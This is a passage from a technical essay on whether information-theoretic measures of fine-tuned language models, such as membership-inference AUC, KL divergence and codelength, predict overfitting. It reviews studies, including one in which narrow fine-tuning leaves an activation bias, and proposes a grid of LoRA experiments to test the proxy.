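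These AUCs can be converted to bits. If a coin toss had decided which text of each pair went into the training set, the AUC would be the accuracy of guessing the toss. An AUC of 0.895 then implies at least 0.52 bits per pair, and 0.957 implies at least 0.74. For a loss between 0 and 1, Steinke and Zakynthinou's bound on the gap would be at least 0.85 after the first epoch and above 1 after the third. Since the gap cannot exceed 1 for such a loss, the bound would guarantee almost nothing after one epoch and nothing after three, whatever the actual gap was.

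Attack success was also very high in models that had not begun to overfit, as judged by validation loss. For their main tests, Ilić and colleagues kept the checkpoint where this loss was lowest. The attack still reached an AUC of 0.993 on the smallest GPT-2, fully fine-tuned on XSum. When the same model was fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter, the AUC was only 0.553. The adapter may have stored less about each text, or the LoRA run may have fitted the training data less closely.

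Part of the link between membership and the generalisation gap holds by definition, as it does for counterfactual memorisation. *TRAP* (2026), which proposes a penalty to reduce memorisation, proves this for losses. If a reference model is trained in the same way on a separate sample from the same source, the fine-tuned model's average advantage over it on the training texts equals the generalisation gap in expectation. This equality no longer holds if only the fine-tuned model is trained with a penalty on the advantage. *TRAP* notes that the advantage is then a training signal and no longer an estimate of the gap. A compression penalty can make the compression measure unreliable in the same way, because training may lower the reading without narrowing the gap.

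An artificial language gives cleaner evidence because the source is known exactly. Wang and colleagues, who trained models on six-token strings, repeatedly compared random samples of training strings with unseen grammatical ones. Early in training, a training string was about equally likely to have the longer or the shorter codelength, so the models had improved without favouring the strings they had seen. When the two larger models later memorised training strings, example-specific information appeared and held-out performance worsened at the same time. This is consistent with Morris and colleagues' finding that test loss on web text peaked near capacity.

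### Harm to other tasks

The information bounds concern new data from the same source as the training set. They do not cover task-specific overfitting, so they leave open whether stored information is a warning sign of it.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied models trained on narrow material, such as invented documents that all assert the same false facts about baking. The researchers ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in a middle layer's activations at the first few tokens. This average contained a clear trace of the fine-tuning topic. When they added it to the activations of the model trained on the baking documents, the model wrote about baking even in reply to unrelated requests.

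To test whether this constant bias was a form of overfitting, they removed it. Let d be the average difference, h_ft an activation in the fine-tuned model and h_base the activation at the same place in the original. They replaced h_ft with

P·h_base + (I − P)·h_ft, where P = ddᵀ/‖d‖²

This restores the original activation along the direction d and leaves everything else as it is in the fine-tuned model. In all three models tested, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, removing the bias raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents. On ordinary web text, removing it lowered the loss for Qwen and Llama, so the bias had been making their predictions there worse. For Gemma, the loss on web text rose slightly, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect, so the result is unclear.

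Mixing ordinary text into the training data greatly reduced the bias, even at one web text for every ten fine-tuning documents, though Llama then learned the false facts less well. Similarly, DeepSeekMath's model kept more of its programming ability when its training mixed code with mathematics.

The bias is hard to detect with example-specific measures because it comes from something all the documents share. Any other training set from the same source would produce much the same bias, so it adds almost nothing to the mutual information I(W;S) when the source is fixed, and nothing to unintended memorisation. Testing the model on new documents about the same false facts would not reveal the bias either, because it probably helps the model predict those too.

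A KL divergence from a prior centred on the pretrained model does count the bias, because it counts every change in the weights. The broad measure may therefore be a better warning of harm to other tasks than the example-specific one, even though its theorem does not cover such harm. But it also counts useful changes, so a model that learned a new skill and lost nothing could have the same reading as one that now brings up baking in every conversation. Measuring the loss on ordinary text distinguishes the two directly.

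### An experiment that would test the proxy

A proper test would apply the approach of Jiang and colleagues to fine-tuning. It could train LoRA adapters for a small pretrained model with every combination of three values for each of five settings, such as learning rate, batch size, rank, weight decay and number of examples. This would take 243 runs for each source of data, or 729 with three random seeds. The examples would be paired, with a coin toss deciding which one of each pair goes into the training set, and none should have been in the pretraining data.

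A test of whether higher readings go with overfitting would need at least three data sources. The first is an artificial language, which provides an exact reference model. The second is a set of worked solutions to mathematics problems, which resemble real use. The third is a source with many rare subtypes, which can be used to test Feldman's argument that memorising single examples can lower the error on new data.

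All runs would stop at the same training loss. This prevents the training loss from predicting the gap, but it also hides the disagreement about what overfitting is, because the run with the widest gap is then also the run with the highest held-out loss. The experiment therefore needs checkpoints from throughout each run, to see whether a reading rises before the held-out loss does, and whether it rises just as much in runs where the held-out loss keeps falling.

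At each checkpoint, researchers would record several readings:

- the squared distance from the pretrained weights
- ½δᵀFδ for the whole change, and the sum of the same quantity over single updates, which *Learning to Think* uses
- a Gaussian KL divergence, with the noise really added to the weights
- the codelength saved on training texts compared with a reference model
- the accuracy of membership guesses on the pairs

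The last two use the model's predictions for individual texts and are close to the gap by construction, so they mainly show how well any measure could do. The proxy should be judged by the first three, which do not use held-out data. They should also be required to outperform simple baselines such as the number of updates. Adding random noise as large as the fine-tuning change to the pretrained weights would show whether a reading depends on anything besides the size of the change.

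The experiment would measure held-out loss on texts not used for the readings. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring a loss between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 texts. Comparing runs on the same texts usually takes fewer. The experiment would also test the same models on ordinary web text and unrelated tasks, and some runs would mix web text into the training data to vary how narrow it is.

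The three views predict different results. If limiting stored information of any kind limits overfitting, the readings from the weights should rank the gaps correctly when only one setting changes, for all three sources. If only example-specific information matters, the readings should rank the gaps less accurately in runs where the model learns a lot about the source, and subtracting a reference model should restore the ranking. If a model can store more information without overfitting more, some runs on the source with rare subtypes should have both higher readings and lower held-out loss. A reading that predicts the loss on other tasks but not the gap would still be useful as a warning of task-specific overfitting.
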